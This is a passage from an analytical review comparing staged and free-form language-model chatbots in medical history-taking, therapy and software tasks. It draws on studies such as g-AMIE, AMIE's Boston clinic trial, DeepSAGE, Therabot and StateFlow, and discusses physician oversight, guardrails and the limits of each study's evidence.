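Vedadi and colleagues chose the conditions for 60 scenarios, half of which British guidance expects physician associates to handle independently. A laboratory for practical medical exams then wrote the scenarios. An actor played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. (Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can diagnose and treat patients in the United States, often with some physician supervision.) The clinicians also had to withhold individual advice, and then wrote their own notes and messages.

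Twenty more experienced physicians reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them. A third set of physicians rated the conversations and the notes, both before and after the edits.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
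| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after the review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

A 90.0% abstention rate means that raters suspected advice in six of g-AMIE's 60 conversations. They considered it definite in none of the six, compared with 15% of the early-career physicians' conversations and 5% of those with nurses and assistants. In one of the six, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure. One physician broke the rule more clearly by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he would order blood tests that no one had yet approved.

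Only one rater judged each conversation, which matters because the medical students often disagreed about what counts as advice. Sixty conversations are also too few to rule out that g-AMIE gives definite advice in as many as 5% of all conversations.

Each scenario came with ten warning symptoms that an interviewer might ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues caution that a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean a better interview. Asking more questions can still help when the reviewing physician never meets the patient.

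A model judge that also runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the diagnoses, but it had the correct diagnosis to compare with, which leaves less room for bias than scoring naturalness. The human raters also preferred g-AMIE's lists of diagnoses. The treatment plans were weaker. According to the model judge, g-AMIE's plans contained only 38.5% of the expected next steps, and the clinicians' contained 32.9% and 34.1%.

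Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. The physicians declined to send the message in four of the 60 cases. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the average physician time per case would be 0.60 + 4/60 ≈ 0.67 of a consultation, a saving of one third. Physicians do not usually consult by text, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be quite different.

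### What the physicians' edits changed

The reviewers' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, reduced it in 13 and left it about the same in 43. The same reviewers improved the diagnosis in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and in 10 of those from nurses and assistants.

If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse, and fairly good evidence that they didn't improve them much. Part of the difference between the groups may be because g-AMIE's diagnoses started with the highest ratings, so they had more room to fall than to rise.

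The type of editing may also explain some of the losses. g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians, and the reviewers often shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons for each diagnosis. A shorter note may be easier for a physician to use but may score lower with a rater looking for a well-supported diagnosis. The physician raters and reviewers also disagreed on medical points. In 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, the raters thought the reviewer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately.

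Besides making a physician accountable, the approval step improved parts of g-AMIE's output. Invented or misremembered facts appeared in g-AMIE's notes at a rate of 12.5%, similar to the clinicians' rates, and Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected them. Recommendations for follow-up appointments also improved. The reviewers often added a missing test or directed the patient to more urgent care, although g-AMIE's choice of tests got worse on average after the edits.

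The study was also too small to measure how well physicians catch rare, dangerous errors during approval. If one g-AMIE message in 200 wrongly reassured a patient who was having a heart attack, sixty scenarios would probably contain no such message. Researchers could test this by planting dangerous errors in some of the notes and counting how many the physicians catch.

However, a reviewer can't easily correct an omission in the patient interview. If g-AMIE never asks whether chest pain spreads to the patient's arm, the transcript contains no answer, and the physician can only request another consultation. When interviewed, the reviewers asked for more options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a blood test or calling an ambulance, and described the editing as mentally demanding. A physician with fifty notes to approve in a morning might read them less carefully than these reviewers did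 but would be just as accountable.

### The cost of withholding advice

One actor asked g-AMIE whether the symptoms could be "something serious like cancer". It acknowledged the worry, then replied that it couldn't "provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at this time". The reply follows the rule, but a real patient might keep worrying. How much the rule harms the patient depends largely on how soon a physician reads the note, and the study didn't measure waiting times.

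A nurse practitioner handled a similar situation differently. A patient who had miscarried didn't know what "complete mole" meant on her laboratory report. The nurse practitioner explained that it is an abnormal pregnancy that can be associated with cancer, and that the patient needed monitoring. Raters suspected that this was individual advice, but the patient already had the diagnosis, and withholding the explanation would have done little to protect her.

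Urgent cases are harder still because, under the study's definition, "go to the emergency department now" is a recommendation tailored to the patient. A guardrail that applied the definition literally would remove the advice the patient needs most. CLARITY, the Russian triage service, has a separate emergency state for these cases, but g-AMIE's three phases include no such route. A hospital could add one by letting fixed emergency instructions bypass the guardrail, but this route would depend on how well the software recognises emergencies, and CLARITY's detector missed about half of them.

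Patients also lose more from withheld advice as the advice gets better. In simulated care over several visits, AMIE's treatment plans were no worse than those of board-certified primary care physicians, according to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026). The actors in the g-AMIE test preferred it to the clinicians on qualities such as empathy and listening, even though it told them little. Real patients may react differently, because the actors weren't ill and hadn't been promised a diagnosis.

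### The missing free-form version

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with people, but not with the same model in a different design. They didn't test Gemini with a single prompt telling it to take a history, withhold advice and stop when it was ready, a setup that might have done just as well. They also didn't test g-AMIE without the guardrail, so it isn't clear how much of the 90.0% abstention rate comes from the guardrail and how much from the instructions.

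The comparison with clinicians also has problems. The clinicians had to type every question, hold back the advice they would normally give, and write their notes in an online form, without training. Medical schools often teach physicians to link their questions to a diagnosis as they go, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the ban on discussing diagnoses may have disrupted their reasoning. This could help explain why the nurses and assistants did better than the physicians, but so could their extra years of experience. The researchers warn against treating the scores as a measure of how well either group works in a clinic.

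Actors and invented cases also make the task simpler than real medicine. Every scenario has a known answer, and the actors work from a script, so they don't forget details such as when the pain started. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employs its authors.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested a different version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from April to November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment talked with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. This version had five phases: introduction, history, testing of possible diagnoses, delivery of an assessment, and questions. Unlike g-AMIE, it told patients which conditions they might have and presented these as topics to discuss with their physician.

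A physician watched every conversation live by video call and screen sharing. The physician had to stop the conversation if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else, became seriously distressed by the chat, or asked to end it, or if the physician saw a potential for clinical harm. The two versions of AMIE therefore place the human check at different points. Vedadi and colleagues describe a third arrangement, used by the telehealth company Alan for its chatbot Mo.

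| System | What a patient can read before a person approves it | When the physician can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | Questions and general replies, but no diagnosis or plan | After the conversation, before the message goes out |
| AMIE in Boston | Everything, including possible diagnoses | At any moment during the conversation |
| Mo | Every reply | Within 15 minutes of each reply |

Of the 114 patients who started a conversation with AMIE, 100 completed it and 98 of those attended their appointment. No physician stopped a conversation on safety grounds, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could be as high as 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops if every patient had used AMIE.

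The supervisors also spoke up occasionally. One asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports more, with corrections or additions in up to six chats. With g-AMIE, a physician would have noticed such problems only when she opened the note, perhaps hours later.

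The clinic also kept many of the riskiest conversations out of the study by excluding emergencies, pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Two patients who started turned out to belong to an excluded group, because they wanted to talk about something other than the reason on their booking. Patients needed a computer for the screen sharing and tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. They also knew that a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from misleading the chatbot.

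### How accurate AMIE was with real patients

Three physicians reviewed each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of 98 cases (56%), in its top three in 73, and in its top seven in 88 (90%). The 56% is well below the 81.7% g-AMIE achieved with actors. The gap doesn't measure the effect of moving from actors to real patients, because the models, patients and scoring methods all differed, but the simulated figure is still not a reliable guide to accuracy in a clinic.

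Even these results may be somewhat too high. The patient's own physician received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit, which could have influenced the diagnosis that later counted as correct. In 52 cases, no laboratory test, scan or other test confirmed that diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher in those cases, as one would expect if its list had influenced the physician, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

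Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own physicians. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated AMIE's plans as less practical and less cost-effective. The patients' physicians could read AMIE's transcripts and, unlike AMIE, could also examine the patients and read their medical records.

The raters weren't supposed to know which work was AMIE's. They guessed the source in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right. With perfect blinding, about 50% would have been right, so the ratings could have been somewhat biased in either direction.

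The study also shows that a human check can fail when nothing enforces it. In 16 of the 60 surveys physicians returned about the visits, they reported that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Staff had to email each transcript because the system wasn't connected to the clinic's records. The patients had already read a list of possible diagnoses, and some of them met a physician who didn't know what was on it. g-AMIE's design would have withheld any diagnosis from the patient until the physician acted.

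In the other 44 surveys, physicians found the material helpful for preparing in 33 and somewhat harmful in one. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of the visits. Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the conversation, although fewer than half felt AMIE would keep their information confidential.

Live supervision made the study safer, but it required a physician's attention throughout every chat as well as the appointment, so it can't save physicians time in this form. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's publication in that journal in October 2026. In an earlier account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that the study had no controlled comparison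 and therefore can't show that AMIE improves on ordinary care.

### Trials with a comparison group

A larger trial in China, which randomly assigned 2,138 people, did have a control group. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (2026) describes the chatbot it tested, PreA, which takes a patient's history before a specialist appointment and writes a report for the specialist. Specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own, 29% less than the 4.41 minutes they spent with patients who hadn't used it. The patients who had used PreA also rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

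The chatbot saved the specialists time, but patients spent about 3.5 minutes with it, so their total time went up. Because the control group's reports contained only age and sex, a good paper questionnaire might have produced part of the benefit. PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the result can't be credited to history-taking alone.

Google is testing AMIE in a nationwide randomised study with the American healthcare provider Included Health, announced in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The study was still under way in August 2026, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. The study takes place in real online care, so it could provide the comparison with ordinary treatment that the Boston study lacked.

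Comparing a staged chatbot with a freer one would require at least two versions of the same model. Recruiting enough participants should be possible, since Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 people to discuss their symptoms with one of five experimental agents. In a study of that size, one group could talk to a version that follows g-AMIE's three phases, and another to a version given a single instruction to take a complete history. Both versions would have the same guardrail, and the same physicians would review both.

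## Therapy chatbots with and without enforced stages

Vedadi and colleagues did not compare g-AMIE with the same model working without phases, but Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues made that kind of comparison in psychotherapy in *Structure Matters* (2026). They gave each of 66 people one of three therapy chatbots built on GPT-4o to use for eight days. Participants rated the version with enforced stages as clearly more natural than the other two. But they did not trust it significantly more, and they rated a version with no therapy instructions highest for empathy.

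Stages look like a good fit for therapy, since many therapies already follow a manual. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them unwell, has a standard agenda for the first session. Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller (2024) argued in *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* that an "AI therapist" should move through a fixed set of states so that clinicians can inspect its decisions. However, a distressed client may want to talk about a break-up before giving her name. Their design therefore puts several tasks into one state, and the model can do them in any order or skip those the client has already covered.

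### One therapy in three versions

The chatbots in the eight-day study taught the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-help therapy in which adults imagine caring for themselves as children. The staged version has 12 states. It greets the user, asks how they feel, explores what happened, offers an exercise and closes the session. It skips the questions about what happened if the user is in a good mood. A separate model call checks whether the user has said enough to move on, and code requires at least two messages about emotions first.

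The second version puts the same instructions and therapy material in a single prompt. The third has neither and works as a general companion. People then rated their chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Twelve states | Single prompt | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Memory of earlier conversations | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
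| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| Off-topic replies (lower is better) | 1.73 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

Only the difference in naturalness is statistically significant, and it is large enough to remain so after a correction for testing several ratings. The other differences are inconclusive because, with about 20 people per group, the study could easily miss a real gap of 0.4 points in trust. The unguided version's average ratings are consistent with 19 responses rather than 21, so two people in that group probably didn't complete the survey.

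The naturalness result may come mostly from shorter messages. The staged chatbot sent each person about 21 messages averaging 230 characters, while the single-prompt version sent 15 averaging 409 and the unguided one sent 10 averaging 635. The staged chatbot also sent less text in total (about 4,800 characters, compared with 6,000 and 6,200). Elahimanesh and colleagues also think that sending shorter, more frequent messages helped. If they are right, a developer might get much of the benefit by telling the single-prompt version to write two sentences at a time.

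The staged version also had long-term memory and tailored exercises, which the others lacked. After every three messages, a model summarised the user's feelings and circumstances for later use. A model also chose the exercise that best suited the user's mood and then adapted it, so a user who had mentioned a quarrel with her sister could get an exercise about that quarrel. The single-prompt version picked exercises from a fixed schedule.

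Elahimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these features from the effect of the stages. They explain that the agents in the staged version need a shared memory to work together. But they could have given the single-prompt version the same memory and exercise selector, so that only the stages differed. The memory ratings were similar across versions, which is weak evidence that memory wasn't the main cause.

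The participants were not patients. Their average age was 27, and 94% had a university degree. They also had little therapy, with fewer than three chatbot messages a day. The study did not measure whether anyone felt better.

### How a gate scores a client's reply

In that study, a model decided whether the user had said enough. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a score in DeepSAGE, an experimental chatbot that divides the first CBT session into eleven stages, from the greeting to homework and feedback. Each stage has a one-sentence goal. The goal of the mood check, for example, is for the client to describe her mood and indicate that she has finished.

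After each reply, the software calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is a similarity score, *s*. A small language model turns the goal and the reply into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and the cosine of the angle between them, *c*, shows how closely they match in topic. The software sets *s* to 0 if *c* is at most 0.3 and to 1 if *c* is at least 0.7. Between those values,

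*s* = (*c* − 0.3) / 0.4.

The second number, *e*, is another model's estimate of the probability that the goal sentence follows from the reply. The gate score is the average of the two:

*G* = (*s* + *e*) / 2.

The conversation moves to the next stage when

*G* ≥ 0.8 or *T* ≥ *T*ₘₐₓ,

where *T* is the number of turns spent in the stage and *T*ₘₐₓ is its limit. The limit is two turns for the greeting, three for the mood check and four other short stages, and ten for the five longest stages.

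In one sample conversation, the counsellor asks a client to rate her mood from 1 to 10, and she replies, "I guess I'd say maybe a 4?" Suppose *c* is 0.58 and *e* is 0.65 (both values are invented). Then *s* is 0.7 and *G* is 0.675, so the gate stays closed even though she has answered the question. The counsellor asks whether there is more to say about her mood. She says no, she is at a 4 and tired. If *c* is now 0.66 and *e* is 0.8, then *s* is 0.9 and *G* is 0.85, so the gate opens.

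Because *G* is an average, it can reach 0.8 only if both *s* and *e* are at least 0.6. This blocks replies that are on topic but don't answer the question. For example, "I don't know how I feel" is about mood, but with an *e* of 0.1, its *G* would be only 0.55 even if its similarity score were perfect.

The score still measures how well a reply matches a sentence, and a reply can match well without telling a therapist what they need to know. A client who writes "I've told you my mood and I'm finished" might score higher than one who writes "a 4", although only the second has said how she feels. The gate also scores each reply separately, so a client who gives half the answer in one message and half in the next may fail twice.

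### When the turn limit opens the gate

If the client answers "I don't know" three times, the mood check ends anyway. Such forced moves are common. Zhang and colleagues tested four thresholds for the gate score.

| Threshold | Moves forced by the turn limit | Messages per session | Average goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 53 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 86 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 39% | 102 | 0.68 |
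| 0.9 | 67% | 123 | 0.67 |

At the chosen threshold of 0.8, nearly two in five moves between stages happened because clients reached the turn limit. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 mainly made clients wait for that limit. Sessions became more than twice as long, but the average goal score did not rise.

When a stage can end either because the client met its goal or because the turns ran out, an auditor can't tell which happened from a log entry for the next stage alone. The software should therefore record why it moved on. If the turns ran out, it could also mark the earlier stage as incomplete and return to it later.

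A turn limit is reasonable for a mood check, since a client who can't rate her mood shouldn't be asked the same question repeatedly. A human therapist would move on too. But the same rule would be dangerous in the pharmacy example, where no number of turns should replace the pharmacist's approval. If a client still hasn't answered a question about suicide when the limit is reached, the system should alert a person instead of opening the next stage.

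### The full protocol, one stage at a time and a learned policy

DeepSAGE also has a learned policy, a small neural network that picks one of seven intentions for each reply, such as supporting the client or clarifying what she said. GPT-4o-mini then writes the reply. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy by trial and error, rewarding it when replies were relevant and when clients talked about themselves.

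The paper compares DeepSAGE with three simpler versions. The full-protocol version has all eleven stages in its prompt and chooses when to move on. The stage-prompt version gets one stage at a time and uses DeepSAGE's gate, but has no policy. The third picks its intentions at random. GPT-4o-mini also played the clients, who had either anxiety or depression. Each table cell gives the anxiety result, then the depression result.

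| Version | Average final goal score | Counsellor turns |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol in the prompt | 0.48 / 0.38 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| One stage at a time | 0.78 / 0.77 | 64.5 / 66.0 |
| Stages with random intentions | 0.77 / 0.77 | 50.9 / 51.2 |
| Stages with the learned policy | 0.85 / 0.84 | 46.1 / 47.6 |

This looks like the opposite of the LangGraph test, in which the full prompt did better, but the measure favours the staged versions. The final goal score is also the score that decides when they move to the next stage. They keep working on a stage until it is high enough or time runs out, whereas the full-protocol model never receives it. The full-protocol sessions also averaged exactly 50 turns, which was their limit, so every session reached it and some may have ended before the last stages.

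The stage-prompt version wasn't efficient either. The limits for the eleven stages add up to 67 turns, and it used about 65. If both figures count turns the same way, nearly all of its stages lasted until the limit.

The learned policy's lead over random intentions is more informative, because both versions have the same stages and gate. It suggests that choosing the right kind of reply helps a client meet the stage goal. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because DeepSAGE averaged 0.85 here and only 0.68 in the threshold test with the same settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

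There is no good evidence that the stages relieved distress, even in simulation. An emotion classifier measured how far each client's distress fell from its starting level, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among clients with depression, a plain prompt to be a supportive counsellor scored highest, at 0.93. The learned policy scored 0.79, the full protocol 0.76 and the stage prompt 0.38, but no other version differed significantly from the learned policy. Among clients with anxiety, the learned policy scored highest on average, but its lead over the full protocol and the stage prompt wasn't significant.

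Six mental health experts read 18 DeepSAGE conversations and, in about two-thirds of their ratings, agreed that the conversations resembled real counselling. They complained that the counsellor asked too many questions and offered solutions before responding to the client's feelings.

### Expert scripts with and without a language model

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, tested scripts with real people, using GPT-4o. Fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote more than 1,800 lines of dialogue to encourage physical activity. They used CBT and motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for changing.

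In the first study, 43 people each tried four chatbots. The rule-based chatbot followed the scripts word for word. The free-form chatbot received only a topic and its definition. The third was fine-tuned on the scripts. The fourth received the script's permitted next steps on every turn and put them in its own words. It could answer an unexpected question and then return to the script.

| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Empathy | Resemblance to motivational interviewing | Motivation to change |
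|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.8% | 2.53 | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| Free | 12.6% | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Trained on the scripts | 70.2% | 2.94 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Guided by the script | 96.4% | 3.07 | 3.74 | 3.42 |

The script-guided chatbot asked nearly as many of the required questions as the rule-based one, and people rated it higher on everything in the table except script coverage. This is the best evidence from the therapy studies that a model can follow a procedure without sounding rigid. The free chatbot's 12.6% doesn't necessarily mean it performed badly, because it never saw the scripts and may have asked other good questions. People rated it just as close to motivational interviewing as the rule-based chatbot.

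The study doesn't show that the model needs the script one step at a time, though, because no version had the whole script in a single prompt, the design that did best in the LangGraph test. The ratings also come from one 30-minute session with volunteers, and a single question measured their motivation.

Writing full scripts takes experts a lot of work, so Sun and colleagues also built a lighter version that uses only the experts' questions and advice (704 of the 1,876 lines). One model call decides whether to ask, reflect or advise, and a second writes the reply. In a ten-day study, 21 people used the rule-based chatbot for five days and one of the two script-guided versions for the other five. Ratings for the full and lighter scripts differed by less than 0.2 points on every measure.

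This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the two are equally good, because only about ten people used each. Sun and colleagues didn't measure the experts' time, so the saving in hours is unknown. The choice of strategy may be a weak point. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4 on existing counselling transcripts, it picked the labelled strategy 50% of the time in one collection and 34% in another. They consider this acceptable because several strategies can suit the same moment.

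### Aimi and the limits of following the method

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a staged chatbot, Aimi, with a human. Aimi runs on Llama 3.3 and follows the four stages of motivational interviewing: building a relationship, choosing a focus, drawing out reasons for change, and planning. Before each reply, a model call checks whether the client has met the current stage's goals, and if so, code moves the conversation to the next stage. Code can also move the conversation back, for example from planning to the reasons for change if a client starts to doubt her plan and wants a different goal.

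Eighteen people chatted with Aimi, with a rule-based chatbot and with a human coach who had taken a short course. An expert then coded the transcripts. The table gives medians.

| Measure | Aimi | Human coach | Rule-based chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Client statements in favour of change | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall rating of the coach, out of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

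Aimi followed the method about as well as the novice coach, and it drew out significantly more statements in favour of change. But users did not rate their experience with it significantly higher. Several found its reflections annoying, and one said it "repeated my sentences all the time". Another asked for a suggestion and got it in the form of a question. Motivational interviewing favours the client's own ideas, so Aimi may have been following the procedure correctly while frustrating people who wanted advice, a problem that an audit of the stages would not detect.

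The statements in favour of change are also weak evidence of motivation, because the participants were all playing someone inactive, although two-thirds of them already met physical activity guidelines. Shenoi and colleagues did not test Llama 3.3 without the workflow, so Aimi's results can't show what the stages added. Lee and colleagues' catheter-care study did include versions of the same model without state machines.

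### Messages about self-harm

A staged chatbot needs to be able to leave its stages when someone is in danger. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSAGE with messages from simulated clients who were thinking of hurting themselves, had suffered abuse or believed that strangers were sending them signals. The policy chose the same intention every time, to explore the client's unhelpful thoughts. None of its seven intentions refers a client to a crisis service. The researchers mention a separate safety protocol for such cases in an appendix, but they write in their conclusions that the chatbot has no dedicated crisis response. They warn against using it with real people.

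The turn limit adds to the danger. If a client disclosed abuse during the mood check, the software would still move her to the next stage after three turns, even if the gate score stayed low.

*Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for university students that uses a state machine to track whether a student is opening up and whether they want advice. A second model monitors the conversation for signs of self-harm. If it detects any, the software stops all generated replies and shows an emergency message that counsellors helped to write, with links to helplines.

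This override depends on detection, and CLARITY's emergency detector missed about half of the emergencies in its test. The Safespace study provides little evidence about detection, because only 20 students used the chatbot enough to be included in the analysis and the researchers excluded anyone who reported thoughts of self-harm. The override also doesn't require stages, so a developer could add the same check to a free-form chatbot.

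### Woebot, Therabot and symptoms

None of these studies shows whether stages help people recover. The best-known trials that measured symptoms tested Woebot, which followed scripted conversations, and Therabot, which generates its replies with a language model.

| | Woebot (2017) | Therabot (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 students with symptoms of depression or anxiety | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder |
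| Length | 2 weeks | 4 weeks, with a follow-up at 8 |
| Control group | An e-book about depression | A waiting list |
| Effect on depression | 0.44 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Effect on anxiety | No significant difference | 0.79 to 0.84 |

Effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.44 means that the chatbot group improved by an average of 0.44 standard deviations more than the control group. Woebot's result is typical of cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials with 1,301 people and found an average effect of 0.40 on depression, but no significant effect on anxiety across eight trials. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes the evidence on anxiety as mixed.

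Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports larger-sounding improvements among Therabot users: depression symptoms fell by 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. But these percentages are changes from users' own earlier scores, with no adjustment for the improvement among people on the waiting list. By week eight, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot users and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, so about half of the users' improvement might have happened without the chatbot.

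Therabot's effect was about twice as large as Woebot's, but this doesn't mean that generated replies work better than scripted ones. Let *W* and *T* be the improvements with Woebot and Therabot, *B* the improvement with the e-book and *L* the improvement on the waiting list, all in standard deviations. The trials measured *W* − *B* = 0.44 and *T* − *L* ≈ 0.87, so

*T* − *W* ≈ 0.43 − (*B* − *L*).

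If reading the e-book helps people 0.43 standard deviations more than waiting does, the two chatbots are equally good. Nobody knows the actual difference for these participants, because neither trial included both control groups.

The two trials studied different kinds of people, although even this calculation assumes they were similar. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* describes how the Therabot team recruited adults through advertisements and screened them for specific conditions. People with more severe symptoms have more room to improve. The Therabot participants also used their chatbot for twice as long as the students did. The content of the therapy differed too, and the trials are eight years apart.

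In the Therabot trial, staff read the conversations after the chatbot had replied. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The symptom results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot. Woebot's replies were prewritten, so it could not invent advice, although a prewritten reply can still be wrong for a particular person. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes the trial's senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, as saying that nothing replaces in-person care. It also reports that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, which makes constant supervision hard to provide.

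Neither trial was large enough to measure rare harms. With about 106 people using Therabot, a serious harm that affects one user in 100 would have had a 34% chance of not appearing.

### Direct comparisons and the end of Woebot

A fair test would randomly assign similar patients to a scripted or a free-form chatbot and compare their symptoms. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, note that few studies have compared the two types directly. In 2025, Woebot Health published a randomised trial comparing generative and rule-based versions of its chatbot, but the trial focused on safety and user experience.

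The 2026 trials don't fill this gap. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. Both chatbots generate their replies, so the trial tests whether a focus on therapy helps, not whether scripted replies or enforced stages do.

Woebot Health retired its app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. In 2021 the FDA had given Woebot's treatment for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up a review but isn't an approval.

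Darcy attributes the closure to regulation and money, so it is not evidence that scripted therapy failed. It does show that fixed replies weren't enough to make approval affordable. It also removed one of the best-studied scripted chatbots from the market, so researchers who want to compare free-form and scripted chatbots will probably have to use another script or write their own.

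## Tasks whose steps are not known in advance

The therapy chatbots took their stages from manuals that clinicians had already written. Nobody can write such a manual for a particular software bug, because the cause could be anywhere in the program and a programmer has to look for it. Fixed stages should hurt performance most on tasks like this. Researchers have also compared the two designs for longest on software repair, because automatic tests can check whether a repair works. In 2024, fixed stages often did better. By September 2026, free-form agents with only a command line were fixing up to 97% of the bugs in a standard test.

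### StateFlow and the free loop

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares running tasks as state machines with using ReAct, a free-form loop of reasoning and acting. In the main test, the model answered 1,034 questions by querying databases whose layout it first had to discover.

In StateFlow, code first lists the database's tables. The model then examines a table, writes a query and checks the answer, each in a separate state with short instructions. Code uses the database's reply to pick the next state, so an error message leads to an error-handling state and a successful query leads to the check. ReAct uses one long prompt with worked examples and leaves the order of steps to the model.

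| Test | Model | Success, ReAct → StateFlow | Cost, ReAct → StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | GPT-3.5 | 50.7% → 63.7% | $17.70 → $3.82 |
| Database questions | GPT-4 | 60.2% → 69.3% | $147 → $36 |
| Command-line tasks | GPT-3.5 | 32.5% → 36.0% | $3.28 → $0.63 |
| Command-line tasks | GPT-4 | 31.5% → 39.0% | $20.40 → $5.02 |
| Household text game | GPT-3.5 | 55.5% → 83.3% | $6.60 → $2.60 |

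The gains on the database questions and the game are too large to be chance, but the smallest gain on the command line is only 7 tasks out of 200. Most of the cost saving on database questions came from shorter prompts. ReAct sent about 2,000 tokens of examples with every call, while StateFlow's longest instruction had about 400. Prompt caching would make the difference in cost much smaller today.

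Part of the benefit came from knowing a good order of steps. In one example in ReAct's prompt, the model queries a table called "high_schoolers", gets an error, and only then lists the tables and finds that the name is "highschooler". When Wu and colleagues revised the prompt to follow a better order, GPT-3.5's success rate rose to 57.7%, a gain about half as large as StateFlow's. GPT-4's fell slightly, to 57.9%, so a better order in the prompt wasn't enough for GPT-4.

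These tasks weren't entirely open-ended, since Wu and colleagues could work out a good sequence of steps beforehand. They write that StateFlow needs people who understand the task well. The household game, in which the model does chores such as heating an apple and putting it on a table, has a part that nobody can script. Most of StateFlow's failures in the game ended in the state for finding the right object. The model invented locations, picked up the wrong thing or kept going back and forth between the same places.

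### Agentless, a fixed sequence for unknown bugs

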